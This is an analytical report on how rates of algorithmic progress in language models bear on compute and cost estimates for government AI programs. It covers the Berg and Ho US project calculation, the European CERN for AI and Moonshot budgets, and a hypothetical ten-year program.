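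*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes its 7½-month halving time from this 3x, and its 6-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The price-based figure measures the compute needed to run a model, so its closeness to the training figure is partly a coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that running compute is proportional to a model's size, which grows with the square root of training compute. If the whole 3x came from smaller models, training compute for the same ability would have fallen 9x. If training compute fell 3x, smaller models would reduce running costs only 1.7x, and better software for running models or sparser designs would have to explain the rest.

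By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on each benchmark became 3x to 18x more expensive every year. When they held the cost of the run fixed, about half of the progress among best-value models on the science test disappeared. A program can budget for falling prices if its target is a fixed level of ability, but it should expect rising prices if it promises to keep the best model in service.

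*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reaches a much lower figure for the market as a whole. Zhu used benchmark scores to estimate how much of each model's list price reflected its ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 1.7x. Tracking only the prices of existing models would show a fall of just 1.07x, because developers mostly make a given level of ability cheaper by releasing better models at similar prices. Half of the fall at constant ability came in February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026. Excluding six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduces the estimate to between 0.34 and 0.38 log points a year, or about 1.4x.

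The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, which would have been bad news for anyone budgeting for inference. The November revision withdrew that claim. Zhu had applied token counts from a single date in the summer of 2026 to earlier months, so his data could not show how much each model's token use had changed. All of his estimates of the price per task are now consistent with a rise, a fall or no change.

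A study of the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level of performance found a fall of about 13x a year since 2023. Epoch AI published that figure in September 2026 in an article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye. The main price estimates therefore differ by a factor of nearly eight:

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token at constant ability, all models | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) |
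| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value open models | about 3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | 5x to 12x |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to complete a task at a given level | 13x |

An agency that always switches to the cheapest adequate model can plan on a figure near the bottom of the table. Procurement rules, security checks and the work of changing systems prevent most agencies from switching so freely, so Zhu's figure may be closer to their experience.

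### Aschenbrenner's division

The best-known attempt to separate these gains is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It divides AI progress into physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he calls "unhobbling". Efficiency covers improvements that act like extra compute, such as a better architecture, and he estimates that it grows by about half an order of magnitude, or 3x, a year. Unhobbling covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, letting it reason in steps, and giving it tools and a longer memory.

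Aschenbrenner counts compute and efficiency together in orders of magnitude but gives no yearly rate for unhobbling, which he finds hard to put on the same scale. He describes it as a qualitative change from a chatbot to an agent that can work like a remote employee. But he cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues as evidence that unhobbling methods can be worth 5x to 30x in compute on many benchmarks.

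His approach helps with budgeting because it separates a fairly steady trend from jumps that nobody can schedule, so a planner can't treat a good year of unhobbling as a permanent rate. But a program that leaves unhobbling out of its numbers altogether will overestimate the compute it needs. The boundary between the two is also blurred. Reinforcement learning teaches models new skills as well as unlocking existing ones, and it now takes enough compute to need its own budget.

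Tadepalli makes a related distinction in his model of AI research. Efficiency raises the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on tasks AI can already perform, and capability raises the share of tasks it can perform at all. In his model, neither can replace the other. For an AGI program, a 3x gain in efficiency therefore makes existing abilities cheaper but may not bring the missing ones closer.

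### Four lines in the budget

A program can avoid most of these problems by giving pretraining, post-training, experiments and inference separate lines, each with its own rate.

In the budget, the 1.5x to 3x pretraining rates and the fall in chip prices apply to the pretraining line. Post-training needs its own compute estimate, and any credit for past jumps should go into the starting cost rather than the yearly rate.

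Better algorithms do not automatically shrink the budget for **experiments**. They make each experiment more informative, but laboratories have responded by running more of them. Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, even with the compute that served customers included in the total, according to Epoch AI. The largest developers' total compute spending is also still growing, by about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research.

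**Inference** spending depends on the price, how many tasks people give the system and how long each one takes. Hardware may also improve at a different rate for inference. According to the same list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, because newer chips have better memory and connections. Each unit of new compute is therefore more useful for running models than the usual price-performance figures imply.

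The table shows how a hypothetical $500 million budget changes if the next year's work has to reach the same ability. It assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.49x. Experiments get three times as much as pretraining, a smaller ratio than OpenAI's in 2024.

| Line | This year | Assumption for next year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $100 million | 3x better algorithms, cheaper chips | $22 million |
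| Post-training | $10 million | same compute, cheaper chips | $7 million |
| Experiments | $300 million | same compute, cheaper chips | $201 million |
| Inference | $90 million | 3x less compute per task, 3x more tasks | $60 million |
| Total | $500 million | | $290 million |

Applying both gains to the whole budget would have given $112 million. Most of the money is in budget lines that the rate of algorithmic progress barely affects.

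Separate lines also make it easier to count the same gain twice. The 6x a year rate already includes gains from post-training and reasoning models. If a planner uses it for pretraining alone and multiplies it by 2 for post-training, the budget assumes 12x a year, and the compute estimate for year five is 32 times too low. Dividing the estimate by 10 for reasoning models is the same mistake. The price-based rates of 5x to 12x already include cheaper chips, so multiplying them by 1.49x a year understates the cost in year five by a factor of about 7. Longer thinking is the easiest gain to count twice, because it lowers the training estimate, while its cost appears only if the planner also raises the number of tokens per task in the inference line.

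## A US national project with a fixed annual sum

The budget lines above add up the cost of the work, but a government can also set a sum first and estimate what it buys. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, supposed that the United States spent about $244 billion a year on AI for three years, the same share of its economy as it gave to NASA at the peak of the Apollo program. They estimated that this could pay for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote.

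The idea came from a commission that advises Congress on China, which made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024. Berg and Ho imagined that the government would start such a project, pool the computing power of private companies and spend a fixed sum, though they neither recommended nor predicted this. The European and allied budgets, by contrast, are meant to keep level with the leading laboratories. Because the US sum is fixed, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes only what the project can achieve with it.

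### A budget taken from history

The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion at today's scale. The larger figure of $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the share spent on all of NASA. Apollo alone also peaked at 0.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), so a budget based strictly on Apollo would provide half of the $244 billion and buy half the compute.

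Berg and Ho also hold spending at its peak for three years, for a total of $732 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion and that of Apollo at about $98 billion, both in 2008 dollars. Even after adjusting for inflation, the AI project would cost several times as much as the two together.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, by Levin and Maas, used the same method in 2020. It budgeted 0.4% of GDP, about $80 billion a year, for a "runway sprint", a crash program that a state might launch once the main scientific questions about AGI were settled and the rest was engineering. Levin and Maas did not calculate how much compute the money would buy. They focused more on timing and argued that even 40% of GDP would probably not have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know how to divide the problem into parts. They also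 considered a case in which one nearly free discovery makes AGI possible on existing machines, so that a huge budget makes little difference.

The annual sum is 0.4% of GDP, so it depends on the size of the economy and not on the cost of training an AI system. It rose from about $80 billion in 2020 to $122 billion in 2025 as the economy grew.

### The calculation term by term

Berg and Ho give their arithmetic in a footnote:

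0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

**The hardware share (0.8)** leaves a fifth of the money for buildings, power equipment and other costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, goes on computing hardware. Hardware makes up about 80% of the yearly capital cost because servers wear out sooner than buildings, but a project that pays for everything up front should use 68%, which lowers the result to about 1.0 × 10^29.

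**Price-performance (1.3).** Each year, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing speed as it did the year before. Rahman (2024) published this rate for Epoch AI in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. According to Epoch AI, the older price series behind it tracks leading chips at their release prices and includes the cost of the surrounding server. The newer estimate of 49% a year covers chips alone and gives more weight to those that sell most. Using it instead raises the result by only 18%, because the first year's money is spent at the starting price either way.

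Chip progress is also uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Three years at the slower pace would make the training run 20% smaller, while three years of doubling would make it 75% larger.

The starting price of 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar is for 16-bit calculations in mid-2025. It works out to about $45,000 per H100, compared with Epoch AI's price of $26,000 for the chip alone. Epoch AI's data also suggest that chips improved faster than the footnote assumes. With a similar markup for servers, a dollar bought about 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, compared with 2.9 × 10^10 in the footnote's second year.

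**Running time and utilization (100 days, 0.4).** All the project's chips work on one run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. The size of the run is proportional to both numbers, so a 150-day run would be 50% larger. Before the run, the project could do experiments on the chips it had already bought.

Chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the footnote assumes 8-bit training. A project that had to use 16-bit numbers throughout would get 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

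As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to US customers and assumed that the project bought nearly all the chips. That would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough by their estimate for 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the footnote's utilization and 8-bit numbers, the same chips give about 1.8 × 10^29, so the higher figure seems to rest on more generous assumptions. The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between these estimates, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because the headline figure and the check both follow from spending of roughly $230 billion to $244 billion a year.

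The schedule is also tight. Three full years of spending from July 2025 would end in July 2028, but a 100-day run has to start by late September 2027 to finish that year. The footnote gives about 9 × 10^28 for two and a half years of spending.

### The missing factor

The calculation accounts for money, chips and time but not algorithmic progress, so it treats an operation in December 2027 as worth the same as one in July 2025.

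Faster chips increase only the compute bought after they go on sale, so three years of 1.3x gains add just a third to the total. A better training method works on every chip the project owns, including the old ones, so the missing term for algorithmic progress would multiply the whole result by g^2.5. The exponent is the two and a half years from July 2025 to the end of 2027.

| Yearly rate of algorithmic progress | Gain over 2.5 years | Effective compute, 2025 methods | Gain in ability over a run of Grok 3's size |
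|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1x | 2 × 10^29 | 1.0 units |
| 1.5x | 2.8x | 5.5 × 10^29 | 1.2 units |
| 3x | 16x | 3.1 × 10^30 | 1.5 units |
| 6x | 88x | 1.8 × 10^31 | 1.8 units |
| 10x | 316x | 6.3 × 10^31 | 2.0 units |

The last column uses the Rosetta Stone paper's ability scale and its central estimate of k. The column is only a rough guide, because no run in that paper's data came near 10^29 FLOP. Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 1.5x to 10x a year multiplies effective compute by 115 but adds about 0.8 units of ability, or 1.5 times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

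For a project that hopes to reach AGI first, a frontier rate of 3x to 6x a year is a more sensible assumption than the catch-up estimates. Its research compute would also keep growing, so one reason for assuming a lower rate under a flat budget would not apply. Pooling the laboratories might add a one-time gain by giving every team the best methods that any of them has, though the most efficient laboratory would gain least. Secrecy could slow progress if it cut the project off from outside researchers.

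Since the sum is fixed, the project also has to decide how much to spend on finding better methods. If it moved 10% of its budget, about $24 billion a year, from chips to research, the training run would shrink by 10%. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to about 3.13x a year would make up the loss over two and a half years. That looks like a good trade, but there is little evidence on whether more researchers can speed up progress without more compute, and the project might not find enough good people to hire with $24 billion a year.

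### Power, chips and trial runs

Berg and Ho discuss several reasons why the run might be smaller than they estimate, and they analyze electricity in the most detail. They calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, and they think the United States could supply it. Power companies had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to put the project's orders first. They estimate that the generating plant would cost only about $8 billion.

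The 7.4 GW figure is probably too low. It appears to assume that chips running at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their peak power, whereas Epoch AI's cost model for data centers assumes that they draw 71%. That difference alone would raise the requirement to about 13 GW. Epoch AI also expects Meta's planned Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, with about 1.7 GW of power for the computing equipment. At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 12 GW, more than the planned gas capacity. The largest data center in November 2026 had a capacity of 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

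Fitting the training run on a single site is a further difficulty. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2027 would hold 3.5 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP under the footnote's assumptions. A national project might build a larger site or link several, but companies have so far demonstrated training across linked sites only on runs smaller than the leading ones.

The chips may be easier to get than in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100 equivalents worldwide. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing at its recent 2.6x a year, 27 million would be about a fifth of the stock by the end of 2027. But Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt the project and also cut off its chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is becoming a binding constraint.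 Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, dominate its production, and a US president can't order them to put the project first.

Money does little to shorten the time needed for trial runs. Developers test new methods at intermediate sizes before they commit to a very large run, and each test has to wait for the one before. Berg and Ho suggest that this sequence may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. If trial runs limited the project to the usual growth of 4x a year, its largest run at the end of 2027 would be about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, one-sixteenth of the headline estimate.

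| Uncertain quantity | Range | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware share of the purchase cost | 68% or 80% | 1.2x |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% or 0.8% | 2x |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.06x to 2x a year | 2.2x |
| Number of sites | largest one planned for 2027, or enough for the full run | 8x |
| Trial runs | ordinary growth or the full run | 16x |
| Algorithmic progress, likely range | 3x to 6x a year | 5.7x |
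| Algorithmic progress, wide range | 1.5x to 10x a year | 115x |

The likely range for algorithmic progress matters about as much as the number of sites, and less than trial runs. Only the wide range matters more than every physical limit in the table. But leaving out algorithmic progress altogether is a larger error than leaving out any physical limit except trial runs, even if progress is only 3x a year. The 16x gain at that rate happens to equal the project's entire intended lead over the ordinary trend.

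### Private spending in 2026

In July 2025, $244 billion a year for AI looked like wartime spending, but the four largest US cloud companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, nearly three times the project's annual sum. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their October plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, led by Amazon at $220 billion. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, and much of the AI share goes to serving customers. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking within the United States, a narrower measure, reached about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). NASA's spending peaked at about the same share.

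The spending assumption has therefore held up as an estimate of what the country can afford, but spending at that level would no longer be exceptional. If the project's money came on top of private spending, the project would compete for the same chips and probably raise their price, an effect that Berg and Ho acknowledge but leave out. If the project took over private resources instead, its main contribution would be to pool them in one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5 and bring scaling forward by about a year. Without a national project, algorithmic progress would give every laboratory the same gain in about 10 months at 6x a year and 16 months at 3x. At 1.5x a year it would take nearly four years, and the case for pooling would be much stronger.

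## Two budgets for matching the leading laboratories

Berg and Ho started with a budget and estimated what it could train. Two proposals for Europe and its allies instead start with roughly the computing power that the leading laboratories planned to install, and estimate its cost. In 2024 a Brussels think tank estimated €30–35 billion over three years. In June 2026 a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated about $500 billion over four years. The second estimate is more than ten times the first, even though the compute needed for any given ability fell, probably severalfold, between those dates.

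### CERN for AI

*CERN for AI*, a think tank report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund together. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had called for an AI research council on similar lines, and experts had estimated that such a project would cost anywhere from €25 billion to €110 billion. The report itemises the cost of an institution whose infrastructure would be competitive with that of the leading private companies by 2026. It estimates that this would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each of which contains two B200 AI chips. For comparison, OpenAI and xAI expected to have sites with 100,000 superchips by 2025, and Google DeepMind had ordered at least 400,000.

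| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Interconnect | 28% extra within racks, 15% between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, 470 MW | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% utilization | €1.5 billion |
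| Other operations | lump sum | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

The itemised budget in the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. Its stated markups give about €5.6 billion for interconnect, and its stated energy assumptions give only €0.9 billion. The think tank's web page for the paper gives a single figure of €35 billion, about 11% above the itemised total.

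Juijn and colleagues knew about algorithmic progress but left it out of their cost assumptions, so it did not affect the number of chips. They reproduced Epoch AI's chart with the 22,000x gain from the 2024 study. They also pointed out that GPT-4o mini cost 100 to 200 times less to use than the original GPT-4, released about 16 months earlier, and seemed to perform about as well. They took this price drop, roughly 32x to 53x a year, as a sign that algorithmic progress was speeding up.

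Algorithms do affect the choice of research in their proposal. They advised Europe not to compete with American companies on current methods, partly because those companies had "years of confidential algorithmic progress" behind them. Instead, the institution would run three to ten programs on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and train large models alongside them. They argued that whichever approach worked would still need a lot of compute, since scaling laws hold for many kinds of design. The budget is therefore meant to match the leaders' machines but not their methods. They also thought it would make less sense for the institution to build all of its own models from scratch if open models stayed at the frontier, but they gave no lower figure for that case.

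Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, repeated the €30–35 billion figure, of which about €25 billion would go to data centers. The paper came out about a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centers. DeepSeek had also just shown how much a Chinese company with relatively few resources could do. Petropoulos and colleagues kept the same figure after discussing both Stargate, which suggested that matching the leaders would cost more, and DeepSeek, which suggested that it might cost less. They warned that the money would pay only for a first round, because AI chips last about four years on average. They also wanted at least a quarter of compute and staff spending to go to basic research, which leaves less for training frontier models.

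### The Moonshot

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out what a coalition of allied democracies would need in order to own a frontier model. Leicht wrote it days after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. He doesn't expect any of this to happen, and says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan would never work.

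| Item | What it covers | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, 5–6 GW | $275–300 billion |
| Political insulation | energy subsidies, payments to affected people and regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | about 3,150 people, and the shares they give up by leaving | $65 billion |
| Acquisitions | roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector | $25 billion |
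| Early compute | rented chips and public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Power | $3 billion to run, $10 billion for grid and generation | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents | first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | | $486–511 billion |

Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. Leicht set the number of chips by assuming the project needs about as much compute as one major US laboratory has already scheduled. The project would serve few customers and so need less inference, but it might need more research compute. He also assumes that the American laboratories will add to their present plans, so by his own account the total is based on plans they will exceed.

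Leicht says that he is not an expert on chips or data centers and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His estimate for the largest item, 5–6 GW of data centers, is reasonably plausible. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $220–264 billion, and Leicht deliberately adds a premium for an inexperienced builder in a tight market. His staff figures are less consistent. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but four years at his own pay rates of $5–8 million a year comes to between $3 billion and $5 billion. This difference hardly matters in a total of $500 billion.

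### Comparing the sums

At about $1.10 to the euro, €31.5 billion is about $35 billion, so Leicht's total is about 14 times as large. Part of the gap comes from the greater length of Leicht's program, so the yearly ratio is lower, about 11. Leicht also budgets for acquisitions, political insulation, rented compute and foreign AI agents, which Juijn and colleagues did not include. Without those items, the yearly ratio falls to about 8.

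Chips account for most of the remaining difference. Leicht budgets for 7.5 times as many, at about 1.4 times the cost per chip, including buildings. Pay also differs. Both projects employ roughly 3,000 people, but Juijn and colleagues budgeted €500,000 a year for each, while Leicht's $40 billion for the main technical staff works out at more than $3 million a year each. He reasons that the project has no shares to offer, so it must pay in cash what American laboratories pay in stock.

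Both proposals price chips of the same generation, so their chip counts are directly comparable. If algorithms improved 3x a year over the roughly 21 months between the two publications, the compute needed for a fixed ability fell about 7x, and work that took 400,000 chips in 2024 would take about 58,000 in 2026. At 1.5x a year, it would take about half as many chips as in 2024. Yet the order grew to 3 million chips, which at 3x a year would provide about 50 times the effective compute of the original 400,000 in 2024.

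The simple formula for a frontier-matching target predicts a rise of 3.4x a year, or about 8x in 21 months, and the two compute lines differ by a factor of nearly 11. That match is closer than one would expect from such rough inputs, and the formula describes single training runs rather than whole build-outs, but it correctly predicts an increase.

The smaller plan would also have missed its target. Its 470 MW of computing equipment would draw about 590 MW with cooling, spread over as many as five sites. That is less than two thirds of the capacity of the largest single data center today. Juijn and colleagues had aimed to match the 2026 frontier as it looked in 2024, and companies then built more than they had announced.

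### Why progress doesn't lower the bill

Since the leading laboratories put their algorithmic gains into more able models, a program that wants to keep level must have the same effective compute:

F × g^t = R × g^t

A program matches its rivals when F × g^t = R × g^t, where F is the program's training compute, R is its rivals', g is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, and t is the number of years since the base year. The gain g^t cancels, so F has to equal R whether g is 1.5 or 20. The claim that "compute needs are falling 3x a year" applies to reaching a fixed level of ability, so it gives a finance ministry no reason to expect a smaller budget request from a program that aims to match the frontier.

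Growth in R raises the budget. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with an interview podcast, that starting six months later would cost at least $100 billion more. He said that by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, the project would need something like $1 trillion, because chips would be scarcer, the laboratories would be further ahead and less willing to share their coding agents, and Washington would be more alert to the project. These reasons all concern rivals and politics, and he offered no calculation.

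A rise from $500 billion to $600 billion in half a year is 1.44x a year, far slower than the 3.4x from the formula. At 3.4x a year, his compute budget alone would grow by about $240 billion in six months. He did say "at least", and his total includes items that need not grow with the leaders' spending, but as a rule for the cost of a six-month delay, $100 billion is still best treated as the low end.

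A coalition's governments need months to negotiate a budget, and matching the leading laboratories becomes more expensive during that time. They could approve a yearly sum that rises by an agreed rule, such as one that ties it to a share of what the leading laboratories spent the year before. Or they could fix the sum and let the ability target slip, as in the US calculation.

### The cost of lagging in algorithms

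If the program's methods are L years old, its algorithmic gain is only g^(t − L), and the balance becomes:

F × g^(t − L) = R × g^t, so F = R × g^L

The factor g^L is the extra compute the program needs to make up for older algorithms. It grows with the rate of algorithmic progress, so assuming faster progress raises the budget for matching the leading laboratories, even though it lowers the budget for reaching a fixed level of ability.

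| Age of the program's methods | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year | 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| 6 months | 1.2x | 1.7x | 2.4x | 3.2x | 4.5x |
| 1 year | 1.5x | 3x | 6x | 10x | 20x |
| 2 years | 2.3x | 9x | 36x | 100x | 400x |

Juijn and colleagues worried about "confidential algorithmic progress". If it gave the leading laboratories a two-year lead at 3x a year, a program using open methods would need 9 times their compute to match them. Juijn and colleagues' 400,000 chips would do the work of about 44,000, and matching the leaders would take 3.6 million, more than Leicht asks for. The two-year lead is only an illustration, since nobody outside the laboratories knows how far the best public methods lag behind. But it suggests that the smaller budget could match the leaders' hardware and still fall well short of their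 results.

The 10x and 20x columns probably overstate the penalty, because those are mostly catch-up rates. The leaders' own methods improve more slowly, perhaps 3x to 9x a year, which would make the penalty for a six-month lag 1.7x to 3x.

The extra cost also depends on which compute the factor applies to. If a six-month lag at 3x a year affected all of Leicht's chips and data centers, it would add $200–220 billion. If it affected only final training runs, and these took about 10% of the compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, it would add about $20 billion. The actual cost is probably in between, because developers size many of their experiments in proportion to the final run, and a program with older methods must repeat some of its rivals' work.

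A program could also accept a delay instead of buying more compute. Suppose it uses as much compute as the leaders but methods that are six months old. If algorithms improve 3x a year and compute grows 5x a year, the leaders' effective compute grows about 15x a year, so the program's 1.7x shortfall puts it about two and a half months behind. If algorithms improve 10x a year, the shortfall is 3.2x and the program is about three and a half months behind. Closing the gap with compute alone would take 1.7x or 3.2x as much for the run, which is a lot of money to save a few months.

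All of this assumes a constant lag. If the program improves 3x a year and its rivals 4x, its methods are about a year behind theirs by the fifth year.

Leicht gives no rate of algorithmic progress, but much of his staff budget is in effect a payment to reduce the lag, L. He wants most of the engineers to come from frontier laboratories because they bring unpublished techniques with them, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". His staff cost about $58 billion more than the same number of people would at the salaries in the 2024 proposal. If hiring them cut the lag from a year to six months, at 3x a year the compute penalty would fall from 3x to 1.7x. That would save more than $58 billion as long as the penalty applied to at least a sixth of his compute budget. He expects poaching to become less useful as laboratories divide their staff into closed teams and rely more on AI agents,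 which rivals can't hire away.

### How cheaply followers can learn

Some followers, however, have done well with much less money. Petropoulos and colleagues took DeepSeek as evidence that the richest competitor will not automatically win, and noted that the link between investment and ability might have weakened as models came to rely more on computation at the time of use. A follower can distill from the leaders' outputs, start from open models, and hire people who know what worked. Most importantly, it can skip failed experiments, which account for an unknown but possibly large part of what the leaders spend.

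Leicht thinks people conclude too much from the Chinese models. The few million dollars often quoted for a training run may be accurate, he says, but it leaves out research experiments, the coding agents that a laboratory runs for its own staff, and post-training, which has become much more expensive since 2025. He also told 80,000 Hours that "fast follower" can mean either a laboratory that does everything independently but a few months slower, which costs nearly as much as leading, or one that watches the frontier and copies it.

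The growth rates support his claim about the first kind. If the leaders' training compute grows 5x a year, an independent laboratory four months behind needs only about 1.7x less compute for its run than the leaders are using now. But at the median catch-up rate of 16x a year in the MIRI data, a copier can reproduce a four-month-old model with about 2.5x less compute than the leader originally used, or about 4.3x less than the leader's current run uses.

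The second kind works only while followers have leading models to copy. By the figure Leicht uses, open models now trail the frontier by about four months, and he expects the gap to widen. Followers today can use the leaders' models, see what those models are good at and guess what the laboratories are working on. If governments or companies restrict the best models, followers lose this information and the chance to distil. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival systems. The leaders would meanwhile use their best models to speed up their own research. These arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions, and he has no measurements showing that the gap has begun to widen.

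Leicht argues that a follower is a poor national strategy whether or not the US restricts access to frontier models. If it does, a follower cannot see those models and second place is little help. If it doesn't, importing American models is cheaper than building any. His argument is weakest if access is open most of the time but can end without warning, as it did with Fable 5. A country could then want a somewhat older model of its own for the weeks without access. Leicht grants that a follower would weaken American leverage a little and give governments a secure model for tasks that don't need the frontier. He also thinks Washington would dislike it, because open models a few months behind would undercut American companies and make dangerous abilities available to everyone.

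The neglected approaches that Juijn and colleagues prefer would avoid the race, since a program with a new method would not have to spend money catching up. Leicht calls such bets long shots and expects a laboratory with more compute to find any breakthrough first. The MIT experiments give his view some support, since an invention's value may not show up in small runs.

A country that wants a model as insurance can be further behind than one that wants to lead, which makes its program much cheaper. A program that stays a year behind would need about 80x less compute for each training run than the leaders use, as long as it can study their models and catch-up progress continues at 16x a year. If it loses that access and has to develop the same methods alone, the reduction falls to about 5x.

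## A ten-year program computed at four rates

The US project fixed its yearly sum and the European proposals based theirs on their rivals' budgets, so the rate of algorithmic progress hardly changed the amount any of them requested. The budget of a program that aims for a fixed level of ability depends much more on that rate. The program below is an invented example.

The program aims at a level of ability that needs 1,000 times the effective compute $10 billion buys in the first year. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, since nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. Hardware price-performance improves 1.3x a year, the rate Berg and Ho used. By the arithmetic in their footnote, $10 billion pays for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at mid-2025 prices. With first-year methods, the target therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times what xAI used for Grok 3.

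Doing the run at once would cost $10 trillion. After t years of better chips and algorithms, it costs:

cost in year t = $10 trillion / (g × 1.3)^t

The same formula gives the date at which a single year's purchase of $10 billion is enough:

t = ln(1,000) / ln(g × 1.3)

| Yearly rate g | Training compute needed in year five | Cost of the run in year five | Years until $10 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
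| 1.5x | 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP | $355 billion | 10.3 |
| 3x | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | $11 billion | 5.1 |
| 6x | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $350 million | 3.4 |
| 10x | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $27 million | 2.7 |

The costs differ by a factor of about 13,000 and the dates by a factor of less than 4.

The bottom row is somewhat doubtful. At 10x a year, the program would reach its target in year five with a smaller training run than GPT-4's, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anson Ho's best guess for the current rate is 10x a year, but he also doubts that it holds over long periods. In his essay for Epoch AI, he points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more compute-efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

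### Why the cost moves so much more than the date

The cost depends on g^t, so an error in g compounds every year. The date depends on g only through ln(g × h), which grows slowly, from 0.67 to 2.56 as g goes from 1.5x to 10x a year with h at 1.3x. Hardware progress also narrows the range of dates, because chips keep improving even when algorithms improve slowly. Without it, the dates would range from 3 to 17 years.

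The program's cost is easier to predict if it commits to annual spending than if it commits to a finish date. If it promises to finish in year five, the run could cost its sponsors anywhere from $27 million to $355 billion. If it promises to spend $10 billion a year on chips until that is enough, the total comes to between about $27 billion and $103 billion. That range is still wide, but a finance ministry can plan for it and can stop paying if progress disappoints.

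Bringing the run forward by one year multiplies its cost by g × h, which is about 2x at the slowest rate and 13x at the fastest. Extra money therefore moves the date forward most when algorithms improve slowly. Raising yearly spending from $10 billion to $100 billion would bring the run forward 3.4 years at 1.5x a year, but only 11 months at 10x. Keeping each year's chips for four years also helps more when algorithms improve slowly. The four latest purchases together have 2.8 times the computing power of the newest one alone. This brings the run forward about a year and a half at 1.5x and nine months at 3x.

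If the target needs 10,000 times the first-year compute instead of 1,000 times, the year-five cost rises tenfold at every rate. The program would reach the target 11 months later at 10x a year and 3.4 years later at 1.5x. At 1.5x, reaching it would take nearly 14 years, so the ten-year program would end before meeting its goal.

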